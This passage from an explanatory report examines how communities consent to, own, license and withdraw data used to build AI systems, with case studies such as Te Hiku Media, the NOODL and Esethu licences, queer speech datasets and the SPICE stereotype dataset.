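*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for such cases. In one imagined example, a data protection authority convenes an assembly, deliberately including women and racialised people, to decide whether companies may train image generators on pictures from websites. The companies explain their methods and intended uses, and members who know little about AI get extra teaching. All members can question the companies and other experts before deciding.

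Group consent therefore requires someone to establish who belongs to the group and who can speak for it. A local leader's signature is not enough on its own. The representatives need information, time, a way to settle disagreements and the power to refuse. They also have to decide whether a refusal binds a member who still wants to contribute.

For some groups, even attending a meeting is risky. PARQAIR-MH, a project on AI and mental health, instead proposes several rounds of anonymous surveys to find out what queer people agree on. But Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* that the project's participants have limited influence over later design and data collection.

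### What community archives offer

Archivists have dealt with similar problems for decades. A community archive is a collection of documents, photographs or recordings that belongs to the group it represents. Such archives have documented minority groups in English-speaking countries since the 1970s, and more than a million people in the United Kingdom reportedly take part in them. Jo and Gebru recommend them as a model of consent because members choose and describe the material themselves, whereas most machine learning projects give participants a fixed set of labels.

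The main example is Mukurtu, software that Indigenous communities use to run their own archives. People who upload an item can mark it as sensitive and state their preferences for who sees it, how others use it and whether it circulates. A person could share one photograph of a dance with everyone and restrict another, whereas a typical consent form asks for a single yes or no that covers everything.

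These controls depend on people viewing the material through the archive. A machine learning developer normally wants to download the whole collection, and after that the archive can't enforce a label such as "sensitive". Jo and Gebru acknowledge other differences. Machine learning datasets are usually larger, and many serve commercial aims. Careful curation costs money and concentrates power in the curators, so gatekeeping can be a problem in a community archive too.

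### Queer voices in speech datasets

Queer people have particular reasons to worry about how others will use their data. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English-language datasets for speech technology and two smaller ones made specifically to include queer speakers: the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus (MAGES) and A Palette of Transmasculine Voices.

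| Dataset | Speakers | Recruitment | Gender labels | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | About 5,567 | Paid | Five fixed options | 1.44% |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Open call | Four fixed options | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Crowdsourced, partly through personal contacts | Own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Crowdsourced, partly through Google staff | Male or female | 0% |
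| Fairspeech | 593 | Paid | Male or female | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Volunteers | Male or female | 0% |
| MAGES | 14 | Word of mouth and social media | Own words | 100% |
| Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Social media | Own words | 45% |

The percentages cover gender identity only, because speech datasets rarely record sexual orientation. A gay man who isn't transgender therefore doesn't count as queer in this audit. The zero for Common Voice means that no speaker chose "transgender" or "non-binary", but many volunteers leave the gender question blank, so transgender and non-binary people may still have contributed. Some non-binary people took part in Fairspeech, but its makers left out their recordings because there were too few for reliable results.

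Sheppard and colleagues identify a tension between efficiency and engagement. Researchers can collect recordings quickly through an open call or a paid platform, but winning a community's trust takes time. The researchers behind the two smaller datasets belonged to the queer community, recruited within it, and went through ethics review first. Such a review requires researchers to set out the risks to participants, and how they will reduce them, before recording begins. Only one of the six larger datasets, Edinburgh Accents, has a public account of an ethics review, though the others may have had internal ones.

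The audit doesn't show that engagement reaches more people. Casual Conversations, whose speakers Meta paid, has about 80 queer speakers by these figures, compared with 23 in the two community datasets combined. The community projects let people describe their gender freely and placed tighter limits on how others could use the recordings. All four researchers who conducted the audit had Meta affiliations, and Meta made two of the audited datasets. The researchers didn't interview queer speakers, so the tensions they describe come from the datasets and earlier research.

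### Being represented and being exposed

Developers can't tell whether their systems work for queer people unless speech datasets include them. But if the datasets label speakers as queer, somebody could use the recordings to build a "gaydar", a tool that supposedly identifies people as queer. Researchers have already tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and people have used location data to target trans healthcare providers.

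Speech makes this conflict worse because a voice is hard to anonymise. Answering the gender question also exposes some contributors more than others, since anyone who ticks "non-binary" comes out to everyone who can download the file, while a man who ticks "male" usually reveals little.

A gaydar doesn't have to work well to do harm. Suppose a tool is right about 90% of queer people and 90% of everyone else, and someone uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 50 are queer. It flags 45 of them, but also 95 of the other 950. Two thirds of the people it flags aren't queer, and in a hostile country all 140 could be in danger.

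Leaving the labels out would reduce the risk. Developers can train a speech recogniser on queer people's voices without labels, but researchers need them to measure whether it makes more mistakes for queer speakers. One compromise is to keep the labels but restrict access. The lead researcher on MAGES meets people who want the data to discuss their plans before releasing it. Transmasculine Voices is freely available, but its makers intended it for clinical use, such as voice coaching.

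Some members of marginalised communities want public datasets rather than restricted ones. StammerTalk, a project led by speech researchers who stutter, invited anyone who identified as a stutterer to contribute recordings, and community members pressed for their public release. In a survey afterwards, both speakers and researchers said that taking part had made them feel more empowered. Some queer people would also welcome a public dataset as a way to be open about who they are, but it would be dangerous for others.

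### A framework for deciding together

In *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, Sheppard and colleagues propose a framework for making these decisions with the community. It has four phases: community, project formulation, modes of participation and personal autonomy. Participants can return to an earlier phase when a later one raises a problem.

Participants first ask whom the project will serve and whom it might leave out. For instance, a project that recruited through Queer in AI would reach mostly English speakers from richer countries. Participants then decide what kind of speech to record and who may use it. Reading set sentences aloud is safer, but interviews about queer life would better test how systems handle such conversations. However, interviews could capture intimate details that the project would later have to delete.

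People next choose how to take part, for example by recording their voices, labelling recordings or helping to run the project. They can receive payment, credit or authorship, but being named on a paper about queer speakers' own voices may out a contributor.

Personal autonomy covers the choices that remain with each individual, including whether to withdraw. The framework leaves participants to decide which decisions need group agreement. If most of them vote for public release but it would put three in danger, the project could keep those three people's recordings private or leave them out. With only a few speakers, though, friends might still work out who is missing. Nobody has yet built a dataset with the framework, so it is best used as a list of questions to settle before recording starts.

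### Taking data back

Withdrawal is simplest from the dataset itself, because the organisers can delete the person's entries. On the World Wide Dishes form, the team said it would remove people's information on request, even after collection had ended. But in the points that contributors had to accept, the only right to withdraw was for personally identifiable information, such as a name or email address. A contributor could reasonably have been unsure whether the team would also delete the dish they had submitted.

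Downloaded copies are harder to remove, because organisers can't delete files from other people's computers. They can publish a corrected version, but with an open download they may not know who has the old one. A project that vets each user, as MAGES does, should at least know whom to contact.

A trained model runs without its dataset, so deleting a recording doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Models can also memorise training data and reproduce it. According to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the straightforward remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's data, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. "Approximate unlearning" methods need less because they adjust the existing model, but the only evidence that they have removed the data's influence comes from tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) adds that the accuracy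 of most unlearning methods is still poorly understood.

Individual withdrawal also does little to protect the group. If one of 80 queer speakers leaves, a model trained on the other 79 to detect queer speakers will work almost as well. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers collective requests, using the example of a guild of romance novelists who coordinate before asking a company to remove their books. A community could coordinate its requests in the same way if its members could find one another and agree.

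The GDPR gives people a conditional right to erasure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from Europe's data protection board, lists six grounds for a request. One is that the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. This ground doesn't apply when a company relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, so the person has to object instead. The European Commission's proposal for AI included an unconditional right to object, according to a Council of the EU paper. But noyb reports that the version governments agreed in October refers only to the existing right, which applies in specific cases.

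In 2025, 764 organisations answered a questionnaire from national authorities about how they handle erasure. Some struggled to delete data from back-ups, and some anonymised data ineffectively instead of deleting it. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* notes that proper anonymisation can satisfy the law. Anonymisation works much better for a recipe, which rarely identifies anyone once the name is removed, than for a recording of someone's voice.

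Researchers can also refuse an erasure request if granting it would probably make their work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one dish out of 765 would hardly do that, but losing one speaker out of 14 might. The exception could therefore be easiest to invoke in the small community datasets where a speaker may have most reason to withdraw.

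## Who owns the dataset and controls its use?

People who agree to contribute to a dataset may have no say in who uses it afterwards. Whether they do depends on who owns the rights, who holds the files and who can set conditions for other users.

### Copyright, possession, stewardship and sovereignty

Copyright is the legal right to decide who may copy, adapt or publish an original work, such as a photograph, a recording or a written paragraph. It usually belongs at first to the person who made the work. Copyright doesn't cover facts or languages, so nobody holds the copyright to te reo Māori, the Māori language, though a speaker may have rights in a recording of their own voice.

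Possession means having the files, with or without permission to use them. A data steward is a person or organisation that holds a dataset for others and decides how it is used. Data sovereignty is a people's authority over data about them or made by them, including its later use. People claim it even over things that copyright doesn't protect, such as census figures or traditional knowledge. According to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty*, the claim has a basis in New Zealand in the Treaty of Waitangi, which guarantees Māori rights to data that relates to Māori.

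First Nations in Canada use a standard called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) traces such standards to the Canadian government's history of using data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities. The article also describes prototypes by Indigenous developers that run inside a community's own network, so the data never leaves it.

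In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig describes information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. Craig still thinks it matters who holds the data, and wants Papawai Marae, a Māori communal meeting place, to host data about its land and water on its own land.

The usual arrangements divide these kinds of control very differently.

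| | Typical labelling contract | Open licence | Community licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The requester | Contributors or the project, unless they give it up | Contributors or a community body |
| Possession | The requester, and sometimes the labelling company | Anyone who downloads the data | The steward and approved users |
| Stewardship | Nobody on the contributors' behalf | The project, for its own copy | A community body |
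| Data sovereignty | None for the workers' community | Little after release | As much as the steward can enforce |

A labelling contract typically transfers all rights in the finished work to the requester, so workers have no further claim on it once they have been paid. Karya's promise that workers own their data is a rare exception.

An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to use a dataset. The best-known ones come from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences. With its CC0 tool, the owner gives up all rights. CC BY requires users to credit the source, and CC BY-SA also requires them to share any adapted version on the same terms. Creative Commons warns that its licences are irrevocable, so a project can't take back the permission it gave, even if it regrets the release or a contributor withdraws.

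### The dispute over openness

A student in Nairobi can download an openly licensed dataset, train a model on it and publish the results without asking permission. This matters most to people who couldn't afford a lawyer or wouldn't get a reply from a data owner. Many funders of African datasets therefore require CC0.

Tarkowski (2026) argues in *NOODL* that a multinational company can do far more with the same permission because it already has computing power, staff and customers. It can combine the community's recordings with its own data and launch a product before a local start-up has raised any money, and it owes the community nothing. The start-up may then have no market left. This is plausible, but the argument would be stronger with a documented case of a local firm losing its business because of an open African dataset.

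Some advocates of openness opposed the Nwulite Obodo licence, an African alternative, because they thought its extra conditions would restrict access to a shared resource. Melissa Omino, who designed it with Chijioke Okorie, replied that the communities do want to share but that openness in its current form is harming them. Okorie also found at a workshop that many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them. Tarkowski sides with the licence's designers, but his verdict isn't neutral, because the Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report and Mozilla projects supported the licence's development.

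Restrictions can also disadvantage small groups. One team created more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team couldn't release the dataset because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who made it. Keeping it unreleased prevented companies from exploiting it but also prevented students from learning from it.

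Custom licences can also be incompatible with each other. If two different licences each require adapted versions to keep exactly the original terms, a researcher can't publish a merged dataset without breaking one of them. A community that protects its recordings this way may prevent a neighbouring community from combining the two communities' recordings.

Contributors may also care more about use than control, like the Tattle contributors who favoured free access for platforms.

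### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation founded in 1990. Five iwi (tribes) of New Zealand's Far North own it collectively, according to RNZ (2024). It builds speech tools for te reo Māori and has written Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licences for them.

People who use Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, Rongo, share recordings of their speech. Under the app's licence, the organisation becomes the guardian of those recordings. It may use them to improve its services and its pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit Māori customs and help to revitalise, preserve or promote the language.

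Te Hiku Media restricts how outsiders use its other tools. Papa Reo, the software service behind Rongo, is available only to people whose aims fit Māori customs and values. The licences forbid surveillance and tracking (Kukutai, 2024). Customers of Kaituhi, which also uses Papa Reo, keep guardianship of whatever they upload, but they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could use the service to transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio and train a competing model on the transcripts.

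In the Papa Reo licence, Te Hiku Media explains that it refuses an open release because through one "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". It calls the licence a living document and expects to revise it, which lets it respond to new kinds of misuse, whereas someone who releases data under Creative Commons is bound by the original terms. The disadvantage is that users may build something on Papa Reo and later face different conditions.

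Te Hiku's strongest protection is probably that it keeps the recordings itself. Most outsiders use its tools through a connection to its systems and never receive the recordings, so Te Hiku can refuse or cut off a user without going to court. A group that puts its files on a public website can use the same licence, but it cannot block users in this way.

Guardianship also depends heavily on trust in the guardian. Anyone can speak into Rongo, including Māori from other parts of the country, but Te Hiku, an organisation belonging to five northern iwi, decides what happens to the recordings. Te Hiku has, however, accepted limits on its own use of other people's material. RNZ's published conditions for Te Hiku's access to some recordings ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed.

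### Nwulite Obodo and Esethu

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere. Its designers launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to *NOODL*, a page by CIPIT, an intellectual property research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi that helped to draft the licence. All users must credit the contributors. Those in developing countries can use, change and share the data for free, but must share it under the same licence and keep it within developing countries. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit.

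The dataset's provider chooses that benefit, which could be money, computing time, training or a role in building the system. "Developing" covers any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. The licence has no general ban on commercial use, so a company in Lagos can sell a product based on the data.

The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI, lets anyone use the data for non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. Commercial users need a separate agreement and pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African businesses. A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

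| User | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| South African company | Free | Fee waived on request |
| Indian company | Free | Pays a fee |
| Chinese company | Free, as of April 2026 | Pays a fee |
| United States company | Provides a benefit | Pays a fee |
| French university doing non-commercial research | Provides a benefit | Free |

The third row is awkward for NOODL. Tarkowski points out that its obligations don't apply to China, which has some of the world's largest AI companies, even though the licence is meant to correct that sort of imbalance. Esethu avoids this problem, but a small company in Dhaka has to pay under it, though it may be no richer than one in Johannesburg. NOODL's definitions also cause difficulties for individuals. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* describes a recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, which on its face excludes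 a Kenyan doctoral student in London, though the definition allows for exceptions.

By April 2026 NOODL covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million people in Kenya speak. A team led by Lilian Wanzare at Maseno University held workshops where people who had helped create the data designed the sharing arrangements and chose the licence. Few other projects have given contributors such decision-making power over ownership. NOODL's designers also promote a "split sheet" that records each contributor's role and percentage share, so that any later payment can reach the right people. But the licence doesn't require that the community help set the benefit, and Tarkowski notes that the benefit-sharing scheme needs more detail and examples.

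Esethu's first dataset is also small, with 10 hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read aloud by eight paid speakers. The commercial agreement requires the partners to spend all proceeds on producing more data in isiXhosa or other African languages. This would provide paid work for future speakers, but the original eight receive no royalty under the published terms. Rajab and colleagues say the language community keeps ownership, but they also describe the data's curators as its stewards. The terms give isiXhosa speakers no vote on who can buy access.

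Their financial projection looks too optimistic. They assume that monthly licence revenue starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost and grows by 20% each quarter. A year's revenue, as a percentage of the original cost, would then be

3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16.1

At the original cost per hour, this would pay for about 1.6 more hours of speech. Rajab and colleagues project growth from 10 hours to 893, which would require the dataset to expand by about 45% a month. Reinvestment may still be a good rule, but on these assumptions it could only supplement grants.

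### The Mozilla Data Collective

Small communities could save effort by using a shared platform instead of running their own. One such platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025 with recordings from Common Voice, whose earlier public-domain releases anyone can still use freely. Owners can set a price and limit who uses their data and for what, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). The collective became a separate British social enterprise in May 2026. Mozilla Foundation (2026) reported that more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets on the platform.

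An uploader can now require people to request access and explain their plans before they download anything. The platform also announced a payment system under which the uploader keeps the whole licence fee and the buyer pays an extra 5%. These terms are better for uploaders than many intermediaries offer, but uploaders earn money only if someone buys a licence.

Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the provider keeps ownership of its dataset and grants an exclusive hosting licence unless it opts out. The provider alone is responsible for enforcing its licence, so a village language committee that owns its dataset could still have to pursue a foreign company by itself. The platform may monitor users but has no duty to. If a dispute with a user leads to a claim against the platform, the provider has to cover the platform's costs.

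Users accept some obligations to the platform. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid them to identify contributors, or to host copies elsewhere unless the dataset's licence allows it. If the platform closes a user's account, that user must generally delete the data. These rules help deter users who want to keep their accounts, but the platform can act only if it learns of a breach.

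Communities also have to show that they have the right to upload their material. The platform reviews every organisation and dataset and rejects copyrighted content if the uploader lacks the rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It doesn't accept "fair use", an American exception to copyright, as a justification. This protects photographers and writers, but informal contributors find it hard to provide strict proof. They may not know who took a photo that a relative sent them over WhatsApp, while a commercial picture agency will have the paperwork. World Wide Dishes had to delete entries because it couldn't establish the rights to their images.

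### CARE and the international initiatives

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, give Indigenous communities a broader standard for judging these arrangements. They complement the older FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't require that the people it describes have any authority over it.

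Esethu does well on collective benefit because its revenue has to fund more language data, but less well on authority to control, since the published terms don't give speakers control over sales. Te Hiku is strong on authority to control. World Wide Dishes, an open dataset, can aim at collective benefit, but its organisers gave up most control when they published it. However, a community can't sue over a breach of the CARE principles unless a law or contract includes them.

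The same limit applies to two international initiatives from 2026. In October, UNESCO published the conclusions of a meeting in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre that works on data governance. The meeting favoured "data commons", in which communities jointly manage their linguistic and cultural data and set the conditions for its use, according to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026). The partners are also running a six-month incubator offering online training and mentoring to five or six Indigenous-led projects. The programme could help those few projects, but it isn't a binding framework, and AIthropology Lab observes that a technology company took part alongside the communities that are supposed to set the terms.

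The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, released a framework for "minimum viable datasets". It helps speakers to assess how well AI systems represent their language, work out what data they need for tools such as search or translation, and protect their rights to own the data, consent to its use and govern it. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* points out that a system can translate a language without representing its speakers' culture or knowledge. CODI plans to turn the framework into a toolkit. Communities that use it will still need to choose a licence and find somebody to manage it.

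### Three disability organisations write their own terms

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organisations, representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments, to study how communities might make that choice. Each organisation was assembling 400 annotated photographs that showed its members well, so that developers could improve how AI image generators depict them. The organisations had reason to be careful, because people have used image generators to invent influencers with Down's syndrome and sell sexual content.

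The researchers first interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes. In the Kenyan organisation, which works with people with visual impairments, a contractor had once contacted children's families directly and confused the parents. The organisation then made training on the law and children's rights compulsory for all its members. In a second organisation, leaders usually asked for members' consent in large WhatsApp groups. This was open and convenient, but members may find it harder to refuse in front of everybody.

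The third organisation, which represents people with dwarfism, also had a dispute over who controlled its data. Its conference committee had moved registration data to a website that the elected board couldn't access. The board was legally responsible for the organisation, but volunteers controlled the system, and the board struggled to bring the committee back under its authority. People inside an organisation, as well as outside companies, can take control of a community's data.

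Participants then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright and data licences. They imagined their photographs as a library and wrote rules for borrowing them, then discussed how strangers might reuse them. Finally, each project lead spent about an hour filling in a worksheet with a researcher. The worksheet listed CC0 and CC BY-SA as possible base licences, followed by questions about credit, permitted and prohibited uses, and values.

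All three chose the CC BY-SA licence because they associated community ownership with giving credit and sharing on the same terms. They then adapted the licence quite differently.

| Organisation | Uses allowed | Uses prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training, accessibility and socially beneficial products | Remixing or changing images, defamation, pornography, surveillance, uncredited use |
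| Second organisation | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Defamation, pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, re-identification |
| Organisation for people with dwarfism | Fair representation of disability and diversity | Use by media and for-profit organisations, or in pharmaceuticals or entertainment |

The Kenyan lead might have accepted newspaper photographs but opposed social media, especially for pictures of children, because people had turned images of disabled people into jokes. The second organisation cared more about what the dataset was used for than who used it. Its licence requires every use to support values such as disability justice and respectful representation.

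The last organisation's bans came from its history. It had long refused requests to use its materials to market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence says of its members, "we do not wish to be altered or changed". The entertainment ban covers wrestling, circuses and demeaning costumed characters. No standard licence has clauses like these, so the exercise let the organisations express something they couldn't have expressed through Creative Commons alone.

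Some of the clauses conflict with the CC BY-SA licence they were added to, which allows anyone to adapt a work and use it commercially. The Kenyan organisation prohibited changes, and the dwarfism organisation prohibited for-profit use. If a dataset carries both CC BY-SA and these bans, a company could argue that it relied on CC BY-SA. The organisations would be safer with a separately drafted licence that a lawyer had checked. They would also need to define their terms, because the Kenyan licence allows training but not modification, and developers routinely crop and resize photographs before training a model.

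The ban on for-profit users has a more serious drawback. Companies run many of the most widely used image generators, and the licence stops them from using the photographs that were meant to correct those generators' mistakes. The organisation may reasonably accept this to keep its members' pictures out of drug marketing. Some members might prefer better images, or welcome medical research, but the project lead made the final decisions about the dataset.

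All three leads said the sessions had helped them understand data governance better. They also found the language difficult, and one worried about leading the community astray. Their main doubts were about enforcement. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions", and whether the data's owner or Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, would check that people followed them. The lead from the dwarfism organisation was somewhat reassured by the idea that Hugging Face's users are familiar with licences, but accepted that nothing online is guaranteed. Choksi and colleagues conclude that a licence needs support from technical controls, monitoring and a way to obtain redress.

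The study is good evidence that non-lawyers can work out detailed terms with help. However, it involved only three leads, two of whom belonged to the disability community they represented, and it included no follow-up on whether anyone obeyed the licences. Three of the five researchers worked at Microsoft. The organisations had also been asked in their contracts to release their datasets openly, so the exercise dealt more with the conditions of release than with whether to release at all.

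### Can anyone enforce these licences?

An owner has to discover misuse before acting on it. This is easier when a newspaper prints a photograph than when a recording is one of millions used to train a private model, which the owner usually can't see. An organisation could add a few invented entries to its dataset and check whether a model repeats them, but this works better for text than for speech, and a developer who suspects such entries can filter the data. Requiring people to request access helps more, because it at least gives the owner a list of who has the files.

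In the United States, generally only the owner of an exclusive right under copyright can sue for infringement. If 500 speakers each keep the rights to their own recordings, the organisation that represents them may not be able to sue over the whole dataset. It could if they all transferred their rights to it, but the speakers would then depend on the organisation to act for them, and if it were badly run or captured by outside interests, it could sell access against their wishes.

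A contract can also control use. Users who accept its terms before downloading are bound by them even where copyright is weak, but a third party who receives a leaked copy is not. Under an EU copyright exception, research organisations may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't take that right away. A French university with lawful access to a NOODL dataset might therefore be able to mine it without providing a benefit.

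Courts have enforced free licences. In a 2008 case about model railway software, a United States appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open licence could infringe copyright. But there is no comparable, well-known ruling on the Kaitiakitanga, Nwulite Obodo or Esethu licences. In April 2026, Tarkowski still treated the enforcement of Nwulite Obodo's benefit-sharing as an open question. A judge would struggle to define a duty to support disability justice, so clear rules about credit or payment should be easier to enforce.

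Even with a strong case, suing may cost more than it recovers. If a company should have paid $5,000 for a dataset and its owner would have to spend $50,000 to recover the money abroad, the company can safely ignore a demand for payment unless it fears bad publicity or wants the community's cooperation later. Large companies often have both concerns, and their lawyers may reject a dataset with unusual terms before an engineer opens it. The licence then stops cautious companies from using the data without paying, but the community gets neither money nor a better product, and a careless developer takes the data anyway.

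Communities have a better chance of controlling how their data is used if they keep the most sensitive material on their own systems and release less sensitive data under simple terms. A small public sample lets outsiders judge whether the full collection is worth requesting. Managing access this way requires servers, security and somebody to answer requests for years, which a volunteer group may find harder to sustain than collecting the data.

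## Does community-led data cover marginalised people better?

Supporters of community-led collection argue that it records things about marginalised communities that top-down crowdsourcing misses. To establish this, researchers have to compare a community-led dataset, however large, with a top-down dataset on the same topic, about the same population and made on a similar budget.

### What a fair comparison needs

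To compare a community-led project fairly with a top-down one, both must cover the same topic, because a list of stereotypes about Indian states will contain nothing about caste, whoever compiles it. They must also recruit from the same population. American workers know little about Kenya, so if a requester hires only Americans, the gaps in its data reflect where it recruited rather than what paid crowds can do. The budgets have to match because more people and more hours usually produce more entries. Both projects also need the same rules for merging duplicates, or the one that merges fewer will appear to cover more.

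Most community projects change both who takes part and what they are asked. An experiment could separate the effects of these two changes. Researchers could recruit half the participants through a platform and half through local organisations, then give half of each group closed questions and the other half open ones. Other members of the community would judge the results without knowing which method had produced them.

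Few comparisons come close to this standard. In *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) review how researchers collect stereotypes, including through paid crowdsourcing, generation by language models and work with communities. They conclude that the field has no effective way to decide which method suits which context. In their view, crowdsourced lists tend to cover few identities, while community projects are fairly small but record more detail and fill gaps.

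Stereotype datasets still offer the best evidence, because several teams have collected them by different methods. An entry usually pairs an identity term, such as "Gujaratis", with an attribute, such as "business people". Developers use the pairs to test whether a model makes the same assumption. Coverage here therefore means how thoroughly a dataset records the stereotypes about a community. A thorough list can help developers stop a model from repeating them, but it contains little of the community's own language or culture.

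### SPICE

Dev, Goyal and colleagues describe how they built SPICE, a dataset of Indian stereotypes, in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023). They sent 100 surveys to each of eight public universities, one urban and one suburban in each of four regions. They chose public universities because these reserve places for disadvantaged social groups, and because they expected social media and Mechanical Turk to reach a skewed part of society. A paid local coordinator in each region distributed the surveys.

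Respondents saw a few examples, then wrote 5 to 15 stereotypes in their own words. They received 1,000 rupees for a task estimated to take half an hour or less. The researchers rejected surveys with several unusable entries, such as random letters or copies of the examples, but didn't check responses against an answer key or the majority's answers. The 655 valid surveys contained more than 2,000 different stereotypes.

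Dev and colleagues compared SPICE with two earlier lists, which together covered 27 identity terms. SPICE added about 500 more. For 17 state identities that appeared in all the data, the earlier lists had 33 stereotypes between them and SPICE added more than 140, raising the average from about two per state to about ten.

The figure of 500 is weak evidence about community engagement, because the earlier lists were narrow by design. For one, researchers listed identities, mainly regional and religious, along with attributes, and Indian annotators marked which pairs were stereotypes. For the other, *SeeGULL* (2023), a language model generated candidate stereotypes about geographical groups, and people from around the world checked them. Neither project set out to cover caste or gender, so SPICE unsurprisingly found more of both.

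Free text also inflates the count. Dev and colleagues merged plurals and spelling variants, but kept "female", "woman" and "girl" as separate identity terms. SPICE also had no minimum number of submitters, whereas annotators on the earlier projects had to confirm each pair. A belief that one student wrote down therefore counts as much in the total as one that many people recognise. However, the dataset gives the number of submitters for each entry, so users can set their own minimum.

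The comparison of 17 states is more convincing because the identities are the same. It suggests that people know many stereotypes that neither a researcher's word list nor a language model had supplied. But SPICE differed from the earlier projects in its open questions, respondents and recruitment, and Dev and colleagues didn't test the effect of each separately. They also never gave the same survey to paid platform workers, and 655 Indian platform workers might have produced a similar increase.

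The payments also show why "the same budget" is hard to define. SPICE paid respondents at least 655,000 rupees for no more than about 330 hours of work. At the usual Indian industry rate of 120 rupees an hour, the same money would buy almost 5,500 hours from a labelling company's workers. A comparison at equal spending would therefore give the company's workers far more time, but only because they are so badly paid.

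### Who supplied the Indian stereotypes

SPICE records how many people of each region, gender, religion and caste category submitted each stereotype. This is one of its best features, since a national total would hide differences between these groups. All 24 people who described Gujaratis as business people were in western India, where Gujarat is. Only respondents in the suburban south linked the Mangala caste with barbers. People elsewhere might have recognised these stereotypes if asked, but they didn't volunteer them.

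The breakdown also shows a gap in SPICE's coverage of north-eastern India. Respondents in several regions described people from the north-east as "Chinese", sometimes using a racial slur. None of the eight sites was in the north-east, so SPICE contains what other Indians say about north-easterners but little or nothing that north-easterners would have reported themselves. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that they left the region out.

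About 6% of respondents said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official category that includes most Dalits, and 4% to the Scheduled Tribes, the category for many Indigenous peoples. These groups made up 16.6% and 8.6% of India's population in the 2011 census.

| Group | Share of SPICE respondents | Share in the 2011 census | Approximate number of respondents | Number if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
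| Scheduled Castes | 6% | 16.6% | 39 | 109 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 4% | 8.6% | 26 | 56 |

People who kept their caste private may account for part of the shortfall, since about a tenth of respondents chose none of the four official categories. Language is another likely cause, because respondents wrote in English, which Dev and colleagues recognise as a marker of privilege in India. Recruiting at a university also excluded people who never attended one, and 92.5% of respondents were aged 18 to 24. Reserved places probably made the sample more varied than an open call would have, but it still didn't represent the groups that most needed to be heard.

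These groups do at least appear in the data. A simple keyword search found at least 121 stereotypes about caste, some about dominant castes. Scheduled Caste respondents wrote down harsh beliefs about their own group, including that Dalits are "untouchable".

To measure how insulting the entries were, Dev and colleagues used offensiveness scores from *SeeGULL*, which range from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). Stereotypes about Brahmins averaged −0.74 and those about Dalits and Scheduled Castes 2.33, while the averages for Hindus and Muslims were −0.5 and 2.71. A test that omitted caste would therefore miss some of the most offensive stereotypes a model could repeat. Only 217 of roughly 1,400 attributes had a score, and the unscored ones include several Indian slurs, so the real gap may be wider.

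Dev and colleagues also tested whether language models make the associations that SPICE added. They gave four older models pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". Neither sentence follows from the other, so a model that infers one from the other is stereotyping. Adding SPICE's regional stereotypes to the earlier lists raised the rate of such errors in all four models, for example from 7.5% to 16% in XLNet, so at least some of the added entries matched associations the models had learned. However, the test drew only on SPICE's 500 most frequent entries, which favours beliefs that models are likely to have picked up.

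### SAFARI

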